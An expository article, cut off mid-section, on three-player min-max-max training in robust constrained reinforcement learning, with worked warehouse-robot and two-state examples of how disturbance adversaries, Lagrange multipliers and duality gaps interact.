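# Three-player min-max-max training of an agent, a disturbance adversary and a Lagrange multiplier

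## Background: the agent, the adversary and the multiplier

Three-player min-max-max training is a method in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. It aims to produce a program that earns as much reward as it can while keeping some measure of harm or expense within a limit, even when the world differs from the simulator or the data used in training. The method treats training as a game with three players. The agent is the program to be deployed. The adversary alters how the environment responds to the agent's actions. The Lagrange multiplier is a single number that sets how heavily each unit of harm counts against the reward. Game theory uses "player" for anything that a procedure adjusts towards its own objective, so the multiplier counts as one, although its procedure is a single line of arithmetic.

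### Reward, cost and the budget

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a Markov decision process. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) sets out the finite version, which has states, actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward for each step, and transition probabilities p, also called the dynamics, which give the chance of each next state given the current state and action. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. It commonly gives a probability for each action in every state.

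Running a policy produces a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. The usual measure of the policy's worth is the expected discounted sum

V_r(π, p) = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ],

where E averages over the chance in both policy and dynamics, and the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. One can also read 1 − γ as the probability that the run ends at any given step. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 100.

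A constrained Markov decision process adds a stream of costs for things like collisions or energy use. Their expected discounted sum, V_c(π, p), has the same form as V_r. The designer sets a cost budget d, and the agent must maximise V_r subject to V_c ≤ d. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a search-and-rescue drone that has to return and charge before its battery runs out. If a robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step in a forbidden zone, then at γ = 0.99 a budget of 10 lets it spend roughly a tenth of its discounted time there. The budget limits only the average cost over runs, so a single run may go well over it, which matters a good deal if the cost represents injuries.

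### The multiplier as a learned price

A designer could subtract cost from reward at a fixed rate and train on the difference, but the right rate is hard to choose. If the rate is too low, the agent exceeds the cost budget because the extra reward outweighs the penalty. A rate that is too high makes the agent give up reward it could have earned within the budget. The right rate depends on how much reward the task offers per unit of cost, which the designer seldom knows beforehand.

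The Lagrangian makes the rate a variable. For fixed dynamics it is

L(π, λ) = V_r(π) − λ (V_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The agent chooses π to maximize L, while the multiplier λ is adjusted to minimize it. If a policy exceeds its budget, V_c − d is positive, so L falls without limit as λ grows. If a policy stays within the budget, no positive λ can lower L, so the minimum is V_r, at λ = 0. Maximizing this minimum over π therefore gives the best policy within the budget.

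In practice the two take turns. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual scheme: a gradient step up for the policy, then a gradient step down for λ. The slope of L with respect to λ is −(V_c − d), so a step down that slope, with step size η, is

λ ← max(0, λ + η (V_c − d)).

If the policy currently has a cost of 14 against a budget of 10 and η is 0.05, the multiplier λ rises by 0.2. It falls again once the cost drops below 10. For each fixed λ, the agent faces an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with reward r − λc at every step. The term λd is the same for all policies, so the budget d drops out of the policy update, as Russel, Benosman and Van Baar (2020) note in *Robust Constrained-MDPs*. The budget affects the agent only through λ.

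Suppose a warehouse robot can drive fast, earning a reward of 50 at a cost of 14, or slowly, earning 40 at a cost of 8, and the budget is 10. Then L is 50 − 4λ for fast driving and 40 + 2λ for slow driving, and the two are equal at λ = 5/3. When λ is below 5/3, the agent drives fast and exceeds the budget, so λ rises. When λ is above 5/3, the agent drives slowly and stays under the budget, so λ falls. The best policy within the budget drives fast one time in three, with an average cost of exactly 10 and an average reward of about 43.3. Increasing the budget by one unit would raise that reward by 5/3, the value of λ at which the two options are equal.

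### The nominal model and the uncertainty set

So far we have assumed that the dynamics are known. In applications they come from a simulator or from estimates based on recorded data. This nominal model, p̄, can be wrong. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, stresses that the optimal policy can be quite sensitive to such errors, so a policy computed as if the model were exact may do much worse in reality.

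The remedy is to name a whole set of dynamics around the nominal model, the uncertainty set P, and to ask for a policy that does acceptably under every member of it. Russel and colleagues build theirs from data. For each state s and action a they admit every distribution over next states whose total absolute difference from the nominal one is at most

ψ(s, a) = √( (2 / n) · ln( S · A · 2^S / δ ) ),

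where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and n is the number of recorded transitions from that state and action. With a radius of this kind, as Bossens (2023), in *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, explains, the true dynamics lie inside the set with probability at least 1 − δ. The guarantee is generous to the adversary when data are scarce. With ten states, four actions, δ = 0.05 and a hundred observations per pair, ψ comes to about 0.52, which allows a shift of some 26 percentage points of probability from some next states to others. Ten thousand observations shrink the shift to under 3 points.

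Most of the theory also assumes that the set is rectangular. An (s, a)-rectangular set is a product of separate sets, one for each state and action, so the choice of dynamics at one pair doesn't restrict the choice at any other. An s-rectangular set requires this independence only between states. Grand-Clément's quick check is that no uncertain parameter may appear in the transitions out of two different states. If the warehouse floor may be slippery, a rectangular set lets each patch of floor be wet or dry independently of the others. A set with a single friction coefficient for the whole building fails the check.

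The single coefficient is often the more realistic description, and Iyengar grants that the independence assumption is not always appropriate, but the assumption makes the problem tractable. Grand-Clément shows that for a fixed policy and a compact s-rectangular set, finding the worst dynamics is itself a Markov decision process. The states are unchanged, the action in each state is a choice of transition probabilities from the permitted set, and the reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. The standard algorithms therefore apply to the adversary as they do to the agent.

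The adversary is the player that chooses the dynamics from the uncertainty set. In Iyengar's account, the decision maker first chooses a policy, then the adversary sees it and picks the dynamics that minimise the decision maker's reward. Older papers often call this player "nature". It need not be malicious, because taking the worst case over a set is equivalent to letting an opponent choose freely from it.

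This opponent may be restricted to one choice of dynamics for the whole run or allowed to change the dynamics as the run goes on. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, found that both versions have the same value with discounting and an infinite horizon, at least when there is no cost budget.

### The robust constrained problem

Putting the budget and the uncertainty set together gives the problem that three-player training sets out to solve:

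maximise over π: min over p in P of V_r(π, p)

subject to: max over p in P of V_c(π, p) ≤ d.

The goal is to find the policy with the highest worst-case reward among those that stay within the budget under every model in the set. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) has the same goal, as do Sun and colleagues, who write the constraint as a utility that must stay above a threshold.

Suppose the uncertainty set in the warehouse example includes a wet floor, which is the worst case for both reward and cost. On the wet floor, fast driving has a reward of 42 and a cost of 19, and slow driving has a reward of 36 and a cost of 9. The earlier policy of driving fast one time in three used exactly the budget of 10 on a dry floor, but its cost rises to about 12.3 on a wet one. The robust policy is to drive fast only one time in ten, which brings the wet-floor cost to exactly 10. On a dry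 floor, this policy has a reward of 41, compared with 43.3 for the nominal optimum, so robustness lowers the dry-floor reward by 2.3.

The example is simpler than real problems, where, as Sun and colleagues point out, different dynamics may produce the lowest reward and the highest cost, and both may change whenever the policy does. For instance, wheels that spin in place ruin a robot's reward but break nothing, whereas failing brakes may speed up its deliveries and wreck the shelves. An adversary that supplies one set of dynamics at a time cannot always minimize reward and maximize cost together, so the designer must decide what it should attack.

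### Who pushes which way

With the adversary included, the Lagrangian has three arguments:

L(π, p, λ) = V_r(π, p) − λ (V_c(π, p) − d).

| Player | Chooses | Within | Effect on L | Effect on −L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | policy π | the available policies | raises it | minimises |
| Adversary | dynamics p | the uncertainty set P | lowers it | maximises |
| Multiplier | price λ | λ ≥ 0 | lowers it | maximises |

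This game encodes the robust constrained problem because of how the adversary and the multiplier respond to a fixed policy. If any dynamics in the set take the cost above d, the adversary can select them and the multiplier can then lower L without limit. If none do, the penalty term can never reduce L, so λ goes to zero and the adversary can only bring L down to the worst-case reward. An agent that maximises the resulting value of L therefore solves that problem. This argument assumes that the multiplier moves last and can grow without limit. The order matters, and *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which fixing the multiplier first changes the game's value.

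The adversary and the multiplier both act to lower L, the adversary through disturbances and the multiplier by adjusting λ. The value of λ affects what the adversary does. At λ = 0 the cost term vanishes, so the adversary can lower L only by reducing reward. At a high λ, it lowers L mostly by increasing cost. This pushes the policy over budget, which raises λ further until the agent reduces its cost.

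The name "min-max-max" comes from counting losses instead of rewards, as much of this literature does, so that the agent minimises and its two opponents maximise. Bossens and Nitanda (2025), in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, write the objective as a minimum over policies of a supremum over dynamics of a maximum over multipliers. Multiplying this objective by −1 gives the equivalent max-min-min form above.

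### Origins

The components of this method are much older than their combination. Markov decision processes date from the late 1940s and 1950s, when operations researchers used them for problems such as managing inventories. Eitan Altman did much to establish the constrained kind. *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (Altman, 1998) examined the Lagrangian approach and the associated linear programs, and Altman's 1999 book treats a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput. Work on uncertain transition probabilities goes back to Satia and Lave in 1973, but the modern theory is based on work by Iyengar, who brought in rectangularity from economics, and by Nilim and El Ghaoui, whose article *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2005) showed that well-chosen uncertainty sets add almost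 no computation. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) traces learned disturbances to the differential games of H-infinity control, a branch of control engineering that designs for the worst disturbance and whose game methods become intractable beyond low-dimensional systems. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They treated modelling errors as extra forces and trained a second network to apply such forces to simulated robots, for example at the foot of a hopping robot, alternating between training the two networks. Their game had no constraint budget. Russel and colleagues combined such budgets with worst-case dynamics in 2020 and tested the result on an inventory problem, though their algorithm computed the worst dynamics afresh at each step. Bossens replaced that computation with an adversary that starts at the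 nominal model and learns by gradient descent, so that all three players learn together.

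## What the adversary attacks: reward, cost or the Lagrangian

A designer can train the adversary to lower the agent's reward, to raise its cost, or to lower the Lagrangian, which combines the two and weights the cost by λ. The designer can also use two adversaries, one to lower the reward and one to raise the cost. The choice determines what the trained policy guarantees and which failures never occur in training.

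In this example, the warehouse robot follows one fixed policy, the budget is still 10, and the uncertainty set contains three sets of dynamics.

| Dynamics | Reward V_r | Cost V_c |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 40 | 8 |
| Wheels spin in place | 20 | 5 |
| Brakes fail | 45 | 16 |

This policy fails the robust constrained problem, because its cost reaches 16 when the brakes fail. Some adversaries expose the failure and some don't.

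### Attacking the reward

A reward adversary chooses p to minimise V_r(π, p). In the warehouse example, it picks the spinning wheels. If 20 is the minimum, the policy earns at least 20 under all dynamics in the set, but this guarantee doesn't cover cost. Training doesn't reveal the problem with the brakes because the adversary picks the wheels instead. The recorded cost is 5, which is within the budget, so the multiplier update lowers λ.

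Russel and colleagues reached this design by simplifying a more careful one, which has separate worst cases for the main objective and the constraint. They then point out that the total reward and total cost come from the same trajectory, so they keep only one worst case, depending on whether the designer prioritizes performance or the constraint. Their published algorithm uses the dynamics chosen against the main objective. It also updates λ with the cost recorded along those trajectories, although their update formula uses the worst-case cost.

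They are right that a robot operates in one world at a time, but the cost budget has to hold in every world in the set, including those where the reward is high. Checking only the world with the worst reward can't establish that. The shortcut is harmless only when the same dynamics are worst for both reward and cost, as with the wet floor in the earlier example. A designer would have to compute both worst cases to know whether they match.

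Another version uses the worst case for reward but measures cost in the nominal model, which in the warehouse would give a cost of 8. Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020) trained such an agent on a simulated walking robot in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*. The agent learned to meet the constraint in the nominal simulator, and the multiplier quickly fell to zero. When the robot was given a thigh length held out from training, the agent did poorly on the constraint, as did a non-robust agent.

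### Attacking the cost

A cost adversary chooses p to maximise V_c(π, p). It picks the failed brakes, which give a cost of 16, and λ rises until the agent changes its driving. Once the highest cost is 10 or less, the policy stays within the budget under all the dynamics in the set. This guarantee comes first for a designer whose main worry is injuries or broken equipment.

Training no longer looks for the lowest reward, which is 20 in the warehouse example, and what the agent learns about reward depends on which dynamics are used to measure it. Russel and colleagues' other option, which Bossens tested under the name "robust constraint", measures reward under the dynamics that are worst for cost. The warehouse agent would then be credited with a reward of 45, more than the 40 it earns when everything works, and would learn to drive well with failed brakes. Mankowitz and colleagues instead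 measure reward in the nominal model, which gives 40, and recommend this design for tasks where disturbances are likely to affect the constraint much more than the reward.

An agent trained against a cost adversary can also keep its cost low by doing very little. A robot that hardly moves rarely hits anything, however well its brakes work. The reward term is supposed to prevent this, but it works badly if the adversary's dynamics make the goal hard to reach while the agent is still learning. In one of Bossens's grid worlds, policies trained against the worst-case cost stayed within the budget by avoiding the cells that incur cost, but they never found the goal.

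### Attacking the Lagrangian

A Lagrangian adversary chooses the dynamics p to minimise V_r(π, p) − λV_c(π, p). The Lagrangian's λd term is the same for all dynamics, so it does not affect this choice. Bossens proposed this adversary because the earlier algorithm made either the reward or the constraint robust, while the agent maximised a combination of the two.

The combination is convenient to compute, because the adversary can treat r − λc as a single reward, just as the agent does, and use the same standard methods. For each state and action, Bossens's non-learning version of the adversary solves

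minimise over P: Σ P(s′) · (V̂_r(s′) − λ V̂_c(s′)),

where s′ runs over the possible next states, the hats mark estimates of future reward and cost, and P must stay within a set distance of the nominal distribution. In effect it moves as much probability as it may towards the next states with the lowest combined value. Suppose the robot is about to enter either aisle A, with a future reward of 30 and a future cost of 6, or aisle B, with 25 and 2. At λ = 0 the adversary makes B more likely, because B promises less reward. At λ = 2 the combined values are 18 for A and 21 for B, so it makes A more likely. The change comes at λ = 1.25.

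What does a policy trained against this adversary guarantee? Let m be the lowest value of the Lagrangian over the set, at the current λ. Then V_r − λ(V_c − d) ≥ m for every p, and rearranging gives

V_c(π, p) ≤ d + (V_r(π, p) − m) / λ.

This limits cost, but the limit is looser in worlds where reward is high. In the warehouse at λ = 1, the Lagrangian is 42 in the nominal model, 25 with spinning wheels and 39 with failed brakes, so m is 25. The failed-brakes world has a reward of 45, so the guarantee would allow it a cost of up to 30. Its Lagrangian is close to the nominal one because the extra reward nearly offsets the collisions. At λ = 5 the adversary picks the failed brakes, m drops to 15, and the limit for that world falls to 16, which is its true cost. At λ = 0 the guarantee doesn't limit cost at all.

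The guarantee also depends on how close the adversary gets to the minimum. For a fixed policy and a fixed λ, Bossens and Nitanda prove that a learned Lagrangian adversary comes within any chosen error ε of the worst dynamics, provided that the uncertainty set is convex and rectangular and the gradients are exact. With the ordinary Lagrangian and a single constraint, a sufficient number of steps is

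2(1 + λ)(M + 1) / (ε (1 − γ)²),

where M measures how unevenly the agent's visits can spread over the states compared with the starting distribution. By this bound, going from λ = 1 to λ = 9 takes five times as many steps for the same accuracy. So the adversary has the most work to do exactly when cost matters most. In training, of course, neither the policy nor λ holds still for long.

### How λ steers the attack

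As λ grows, the Lagrangian adversary shifts from attacking reward to attacking cost, and for a fixed policy it never shifts back. To see this, let p₁ be its choice at λ₁ and p₂ its choice at a higher value λ₂. Each is the best choice at its own price, so

V_r(p₁) − λ₁V_c(p₁) ≤ V_r(p₂) − λ₁V_c(p₂)

V_r(p₂) − λ₂V_c(p₂) ≤ V_r(p₁) − λ₂V_c(p₁).

Adding the two lines and cancelling the rewards leaves (λ₂ − λ₁)(V_c(p₂) − V_c(p₁)) ≥ 0, so the cost under the dynamics the adversary chooses never falls when λ rises. Substituting this into the first line shows that the agent's reward under those dynamics never falls either.

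A similar comparison shows how large λ has to be. Let Δ be the difference between the highest and lowest reward that the policy can earn across the set. The Lagrangian adversary then produces a cost at most Δ/λ below the true worst cost. In the warehouse Δ is 25, so the shortfall is at most 0.05 at λ = 500 and at most 5 at λ = 5, but at λ = 1 it could be as much as 25, which is enough to hide the whole overrun. Bossens started λ at 1 in the grid worlds and at 50 in an inventory task, and capped it at 500.

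In the warehouse, the adversary compares 20 − 5λ for spinning the wheels with 45 − 16λ for disabling the brakes, and the two are equal at λ = 25/11, about 2.27. The nominal model is never its best choice. If training starts at λ = 2, the adversary spins the wheels, and the multiplier update lowers λ because the recorded cost of 5 is below the budget of 10. A lower λ makes disabling the brakes even less attractive to the adversary, so λ keeps falling to zero. If training starts at λ = 3 with the same policy and uncertainty set, the adversary disables the brakes, the recorded cost is 16, and λ rises until the agent acts to reduce the cost.

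The earlier argument that this game encodes the robust constrained problem does not rule out this outcome, because it relies on a joint move by the adversary and the multiplier, and in training the two move separately. With the wheels spinning and λ = 0, L is 20. Switching to the brakes while λ stays at 0 would raise L to 45, and raising λ while the wheels keep spinning would raise L by 5 per unit. Each player is making its best response to the other, so neither moves, even though together they could lower L without limit.

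The agent can also reach this position by satisfying the constraint. Suppose it learns to drive so carefully that the cost with failed brakes is only 9. This meets the budget, so λ falls, and at some point the adversary goes back to attacking the wheels. From then on, training no longer measures the cost of failed brakes, so λ won't rise if the agent becomes careless again in a way that shows up only when the brakes fail.

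### A two-state example

A smaller example, which later sections reuse, shows the switch in exact numbers. It is adapted from one that Ma and colleagues built to study duality. There are two states, s0 and s1, and the discount factor is 0.5. Every run begins in s0. Each step in s0 gives a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1. A step in s1 has zero reward and zero cost, and always leads back to s0. In s0 the agent can choose a0, which stays there, or a1, which moves to s1 with probability 1 − p and otherwise stays. The adversary chooses p between 0.25 and 0.75. The budget is 17/9, or about 1.889.

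s0 is like a machine running, and s1 is like the same machine at rest. Running produces output but also causes wear, and the adversary controls how reliably the off switch works.

Let q be the probability that the agent chooses a1 in s0. The chance of leaving s0 at any step is then q(1 − p), and the value V of starting there satisfies

V = 1 + 0.5 · [ (1 − q(1 − p)) · V + q(1 − p) · 0.5V ],

since s1 is worth half of V: it pays nothing and returns to s0 one step later. Solving for V gives

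V = 1 / (0.5 + 0.25q(1 − p)).

Reward and cost are equal at every step, so V is both V_r and V_c, and the Lagrangian becomes

L = V − λ(V − 17/9) = (1 − λ)V + 17λ/9.

The adversary's choice of p depends on the sign of 1 − λ. When λ is below 1, L rises with V, so the adversary minimizes V by setting p = 0.25, which makes the agent leave s0 more often. When λ is above 1, L falls with V, so the adversary maximizes V by setting p = 0.75, which makes the agent stay in s0 more often. At λ = 1, neither p nor q affects L.

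A policy with q = 0.3 has a V of about 1.798 at p = 0.25 and 1.928 at p = 0.75, and the budget lies between these two values.

| λ | L at p = 0.25 | L at p = 0.75 | Adversary's choice | Recorded cost | Budget of 1.889 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.798 | 1.928 | 0.25 | 1.798 | met |
| 0.5 | 1.843 | 1.908 | 0.25 | 1.798 | met |
| 2 | 1.980 | 1.850 | 0.75 | 1.928 | exceeded |

The policy is the same in every row, but whether it looks safe depends on λ. Below λ = 1, the adversary's choice of dynamics makes the policy look safe, which pushes λ down further, while above 1 it makes the policy look unsafe, which pushes λ up. Staying within budget requires a q of at least 8/17 (about 0.47) when p = 0.75, but only 8/51 (about 0.16) when p = 0.25. Every policy with q between those two values stays within budget when λ is low and exceeds it when λ is high.

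The original example by Ma and colleagues has a second reward in s1 instead of a cost in s0, and it requires the total of that reward to reach a minimum. The agent is always in one state or the other, so this total and V add up to 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, and a minimum on the total is equivalent to a maximum on V. Ma and colleagues suggest a minimum of 1, but with these numbers no policy can secure more than 2/9 in the worst case. A minimum of 1/9 is attainable and corresponds to the budget of 17/9. They also take a separate worst-case p for each total, while the adaptation uses a single p for both.

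At p = 0.75 the adversary raises the agent's reward. Attacks of this kind go back at least to Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), who studied a related problem in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*. Their attacker falsifies what the agent observes, within a small distance of the truth, but leaves the environment unchanged. They call a policy tempting if it earns more than the best policy within the cost budget. Every tempting policy must therefore exceed the budget. An agent acting on false observations in effect follows a different policy in the same environment, so an attack that increases an optimal agent's reward must also take its cost over the budget, and an operator who watches only the reward would see nothing wrong. The paper's project page shows a simulated car that drove badly but stayed inside the safety boundaries under an older kind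 of attack, and crossed them under the reward-raising one. The proof doesn't apply to altered dynamics, where better grip could raise reward without adding cost. Liu and colleagues also designed an attack that raises cost directly, and Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, still cite both attacks as threats. The method in *TCRL* trains against an estimate of the worst-case cost, without building an attacker.

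### Two separate adversaries

The trouble with a single adversary is that it has to spend its one choice of dynamics on two questions. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, make this point about opponents that take actions of their own, such as the drivers around a car that is merging into a busy lane. The behaviour that does most harm to the reward need not be the behaviour that does most harm to the constraint. The robust problem contains one minimisation for each, and they cannot be merged into one. In the notation used here,

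min over p of [V_r − λV_c] ≥ min over p of V_r − λ · max over p of V_c,

and for a positive λ the two sides are equal only if some single p is worst for both. In the warehouse at λ = 1, the left side is 15 and the right side is 4.

Ganguly and colleagues conclude that the standard method of learning a multiplier is "fundamentally inapplicable", but the inequality alone doesn't establish this. If the multiplier moves last and can grow without limit, both sides of the inequality lead to the same assessment of every policy. The two sides differ when λ is finite, as it always is in training. Their remedy keeps one adversary but fixes λ at a high value and penalizes only cost above the budget. Raising cost within the budget then does nothing for the adversary's objective, so the objective no longer favors a harmless increase in cost over a real loss of reward.

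Mankowitz and colleagues separate the two questions outright. Their objective, which they call R3C, for "robust return robust constraint", is

min over p of V_r(π, p) − λ (max over p′ of V_c(π, p′) − d).

For the warehouse policy, it combines the reward of 20 from the spinning wheels with the cost of 16 from the failed brakes. The multiplier update uses the worst-case cost, so λ rises here from any starting value. More importantly, λ does not appear in the cost adversary's objective. Even at λ = 0, that adversary keeps searching for the highest-cost dynamics, and if the agent's policy becomes more vulnerable to brake failure, the next multiplier update reflects it. In the walking-robot experiment, λ stayed positive and kept fluctuating for the agents trained with a worst-case cost, even after they had met the constraint in the nominal simulator. These agents also met the constraint on the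 held-out thigh length.

If both worst cases are exact, a policy that passes has the lower bound on reward and the upper bound on cost that the robust constrained problem requires, and both bounds hold across the whole set. Mankowitz and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy and a rectangular set, repeated updates of the two estimates converge. Because this proof covers only policy evaluation, it doesn't show that alternating between policy and multiplier updates will find the best policy.

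Their implementation involves no learned adversary. The agent acts only in the nominal simulator. At each step, the program also computes where the same action would have led in a few altered simulators, for example ones with different pole lengths in a pole-balancing task. The reward estimate uses the lowest value among the resulting states, and the cost estimate uses the highest. This is simple and scales to large control problems, but it leaves several things untested:

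- The uncertainty set used in training had only three altered simulators per task. Bossens objects that so short a list narrows the robustness, compared with a set that contains all distributions within some distance of the nominal one.
- The agent never follows an altered simulator for more than one step. If a robot with longer thighs would gradually drift into unfamiliar postures, the estimates for those postures rest on whatever the neural network extrapolates.

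The method can also be too cautious. Because it recomputes the minimum and maximum at each step, its estimates allow for a pole whose length changes from one moment to the next, although a real pole's length is fixed. The combined objective also doesn't describe any actual warehouse, since no single fault gives both a reward of 20 and a cost of 16. That is fine if the designer wants two separate guarantees, but the combined number would be misleading as a forecast. In the walking-robot task, agents trained this way ended up with costs well below the threshold, which Mankowitz and colleagues take as a sign that the solutions may be overly conservative. They also tried a milder version that averages the reward over the simulators but keeps the worst case for cost, and it was competitive until the disturbances became large.

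Sun and colleagues also use two sets of worst-case dynamics, but no multiplier. At each iteration, they search for the dynamics that are worst for the current policy's reward and improve the policy under those dynamics, within a small neighbourhood of the current policy. They then search for the dynamics that are worst for the constraint and move the policy to the nearest one that satisfies an approximation of the constraint. They run both searches even if the constraint was satisfied at the previous iteration.

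The guarantee covers each update separately. If the current policy meets the constraint, the next policy's worst-case reward can fall by at most an amount proportional to √δ, where δ limits the size of the update. The next policy can violate the constraint by at most an amount also proportional to √δ, plus a term ε for errors in finding the worst dynamics. If the current policy already violates the constraint, both bounds loosen with the size of the violation. Some slack is unavoidable because the worst dynamics were computed for the old policy and may no longer be the worst for the new one.

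The bound is informative only if δ is below about a billionth, far smaller than a practical update. With rewards between 0 and 1, four actions and γ = 0.99, the fall in reward that it permits is at least 4,000,000 · √(δ/2), while the largest total reward that any policy can earn is 100. The bound also assumes that both searches come within ε of the true worst case, which is achievable when the states can be listed in a table. For continuous states, Sun and colleagues represent the dynamics with a parametrised model and assume that it is rich enough, but a gradient search through such a model can stop at dynamics that are bad but not the worst.

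## The order of moves and the duality gap

If the agent must commit to a policy before its opponents choose, a single Lagrangian adversary works as well as two separate ones. Training programs usually fix λ first instead, improve the policy for that value, and then adjust λ. In that order, the game's value can be higher than any safe policy can achieve, and the best policy for the fixed λ may be unsafe.

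### The agent commits first

Suppose the adversary and the multiplier respond jointly to a fixed policy. If the policy exceeds the budget under even one model, they can choose that model and drive L to minus infinity by increasing λ. If it stays within the budget under every model, the penalty can't lower L, so their best response is λ = 0 with the dynamics that are worst for reward. An agent that maximises the resulting value therefore solves the robust constrained problem, as long as at least one policy stays within the budget under every model. The proof assumes nothing about the shape of P, which need not be rectangular or convex, and the same proof works for two separate adversaries.

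In the two-state example, reward and cost are both V = 1 / (0.5 + 0.25q(1 − p)), and the agent stays within the budget under every p only if it chooses a1 with a probability q of at least 8/17. The reward is lowest at p = 0.25, where it equals 1 / (0.5 + 0.1875q) and falls as q grows. The agent should therefore take the smallest q that the budget allows, 8/17, which gives a worst-case reward of 1 / (10/17) = 1.7.

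### The multiplier goes first

This exact form is awkward to train on. In the example, a policy's value jumps from minus infinity at q = 0.470 to about 1.7 at q = 0.471, so a gradient method has no slope to follow towards the budget. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, say that earlier work swapped the order because the exact problem is difficult. They name the algorithms of Russel and colleagues, Mankowitz and colleagues, and *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning*.

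In the swapped game λ comes first, the agent answers with its best policy for that λ, and the adversary answers the agent:

D(λ) = max over π of min over p of L(π, p, λ).

The multiplier then takes the λ with the lowest D(λ). Optimisation theory calls this the dual problem and the agent-first version the primal problem.

The dual value is never below the primal value. Let π* be the best robust policy and V* its worst-case reward. Since π* stays within the budget under every model, the penalty term in L is never negative, so L(π*, p, λ) ≥ V* for every p and λ. The agent can always choose π* in response to λ, so D(λ) ≥ V* for every λ, which is weak duality. If the lowest D(λ) equals V*, strong duality holds. Otherwise, the difference between them is the duality gap. Grand-Clément interprets the corresponding inequality between an agent and an adversary as a comparison of the same game played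 in two orders. An agent that moves second has seen its opponent's choice, so it can't do worse than if it had moved first.

### Two dual values for the two-state example

With two separate adversaries, one sets p = 0.25 to lower the reward and the other sets p = 0.75 to raise the cost, so

L(q, λ) = 1 / (0.5 + 0.1875q) − λ ( 1 / (0.5 + 0.0625q) − 17/9 ).

Differentiating with respect to q shows that L rises wherever

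λ/3 > ( (0.5 + 0.0625q) / (0.5 + 0.1875q) )².

The right-hand side shrinks as q grows. L therefore rises throughout, falls throughout, or falls and then rises, and in each case its highest point is at q = 0 or q = 1. The two end values are

L(0, λ) = 2 − λ/9 and L(1, λ) = 16/11 + λ/9.

D(λ) is the larger of the two. Its minimum is 19/11 (about 1.727), at λ = 27/11 (about 2.455), where the two are equal.

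At λ = 27/11, the agent's best responses are to choose a1 always or never. The robust optimum, q = 8/17, is not a best response at any λ. Its worst-case cost is exactly on budget, so its L is 1.7 for every λ, while D(λ) is never below 1.727. At λ = 27/11, the robust optimum is close to the agent's worst choice, because L is at least 1.6999 for every q.

A single Lagrangian adversary must use the same p for both terms, so L is (1 − λ)V + 17λ/9, as in the previous section. For λ below 1, the agent gains from a high V and chooses q = 0. Then V = 2 whatever the adversary does, and D(λ) = 2 − λ/9. For λ above 1, the agent gains from a low V and chooses q = 1. The adversary responds with p = 0.75, which gives V = 16/9 and D(λ) = (16 + λ)/9. D(λ) is lowest at λ = 1, where both formulas give 17/9, or about 1.889.

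| Order of moves | Value | λ | Best policies in that game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, then adversary and multiplier together | 1.7 | chosen last | q = 8/17 |
| Multiplier, agent, then two separate adversaries | 19/11 ≈ 1.727 | 27/11 | q = 0 and q = 1 |
| Multiplier, agent, then one Lagrangian adversary | 17/9 ≈ 1.889 | 1 | every q |

In the last game, L is 17/9 for every policy and every p at λ = 1, so solving the game does not select a policy. The robust optimum has the same value of L as q = 0, which has a cost of 2 and exceeds the budget under every model.

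The single adversary gives the looser bound in general as well, because two separate adversaries can always lower L at least as far.

### Why a single known model has no gap

The ordinary constrained problem, with one known model, doesn't have this trouble. To see why, describe a policy by its visit frequencies x(s, a), the expected discounted number of times that it takes action a in state s. Reward and cost are then weighted sums of these frequencies, and

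L = Σ x(s, a) · ( r(s, a) − λ c(s, a) ) + λd.

This is linear in x for fixed λ and linear in λ for fixed x. The set of frequencies that policies can produce is also convex, meaning that some policy produces any given weighted average of two policies' frequencies. Under these conditions, Sion's minimax theorem (1958) lets us swap the maximum and the minimum without changing the value. Kitamura and colleagues describe this as the typical proof for a single model.

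The conclusion is well established for discounted sums, and *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) extends it to long-run averages in finite models where some policy meets the constraint.

Suppose p in the example is known to be 0.5. The policy q = 4/17 then has a cost of exactly 17/9, and its reward is the same because reward equals cost. The dual value is also 17/9, again at λ = 1, where all policies tie. Ties at the best λ are normal in constrained problems. For the warehouse robot in the background section, fast and slow driving tied at λ = 5/3, and the best policy was a mixture of the two. A tie does not distort the value if the right policy is among those that tie and no policy does better.

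With an uncertainty set and separate worst cases, L may contain frequencies from two models, both of which may change with the policy. The proof relied on L being a single return in a single environment, and Kitamura and colleagues point out that this no longer holds. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* contains an example in which the frequencies under worst-case dynamics don't form a convex set.

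The failure of a proof doesn't show that its conclusion is false, but here one can see the gap directly by varying the budget. For budgets between 16/9 and 2, the agent sets q so that 1/d = 0.5 + 0.0625q. Substituting this into the formula for the worst-case reward gives

best worst-case reward = d / (3 − d).

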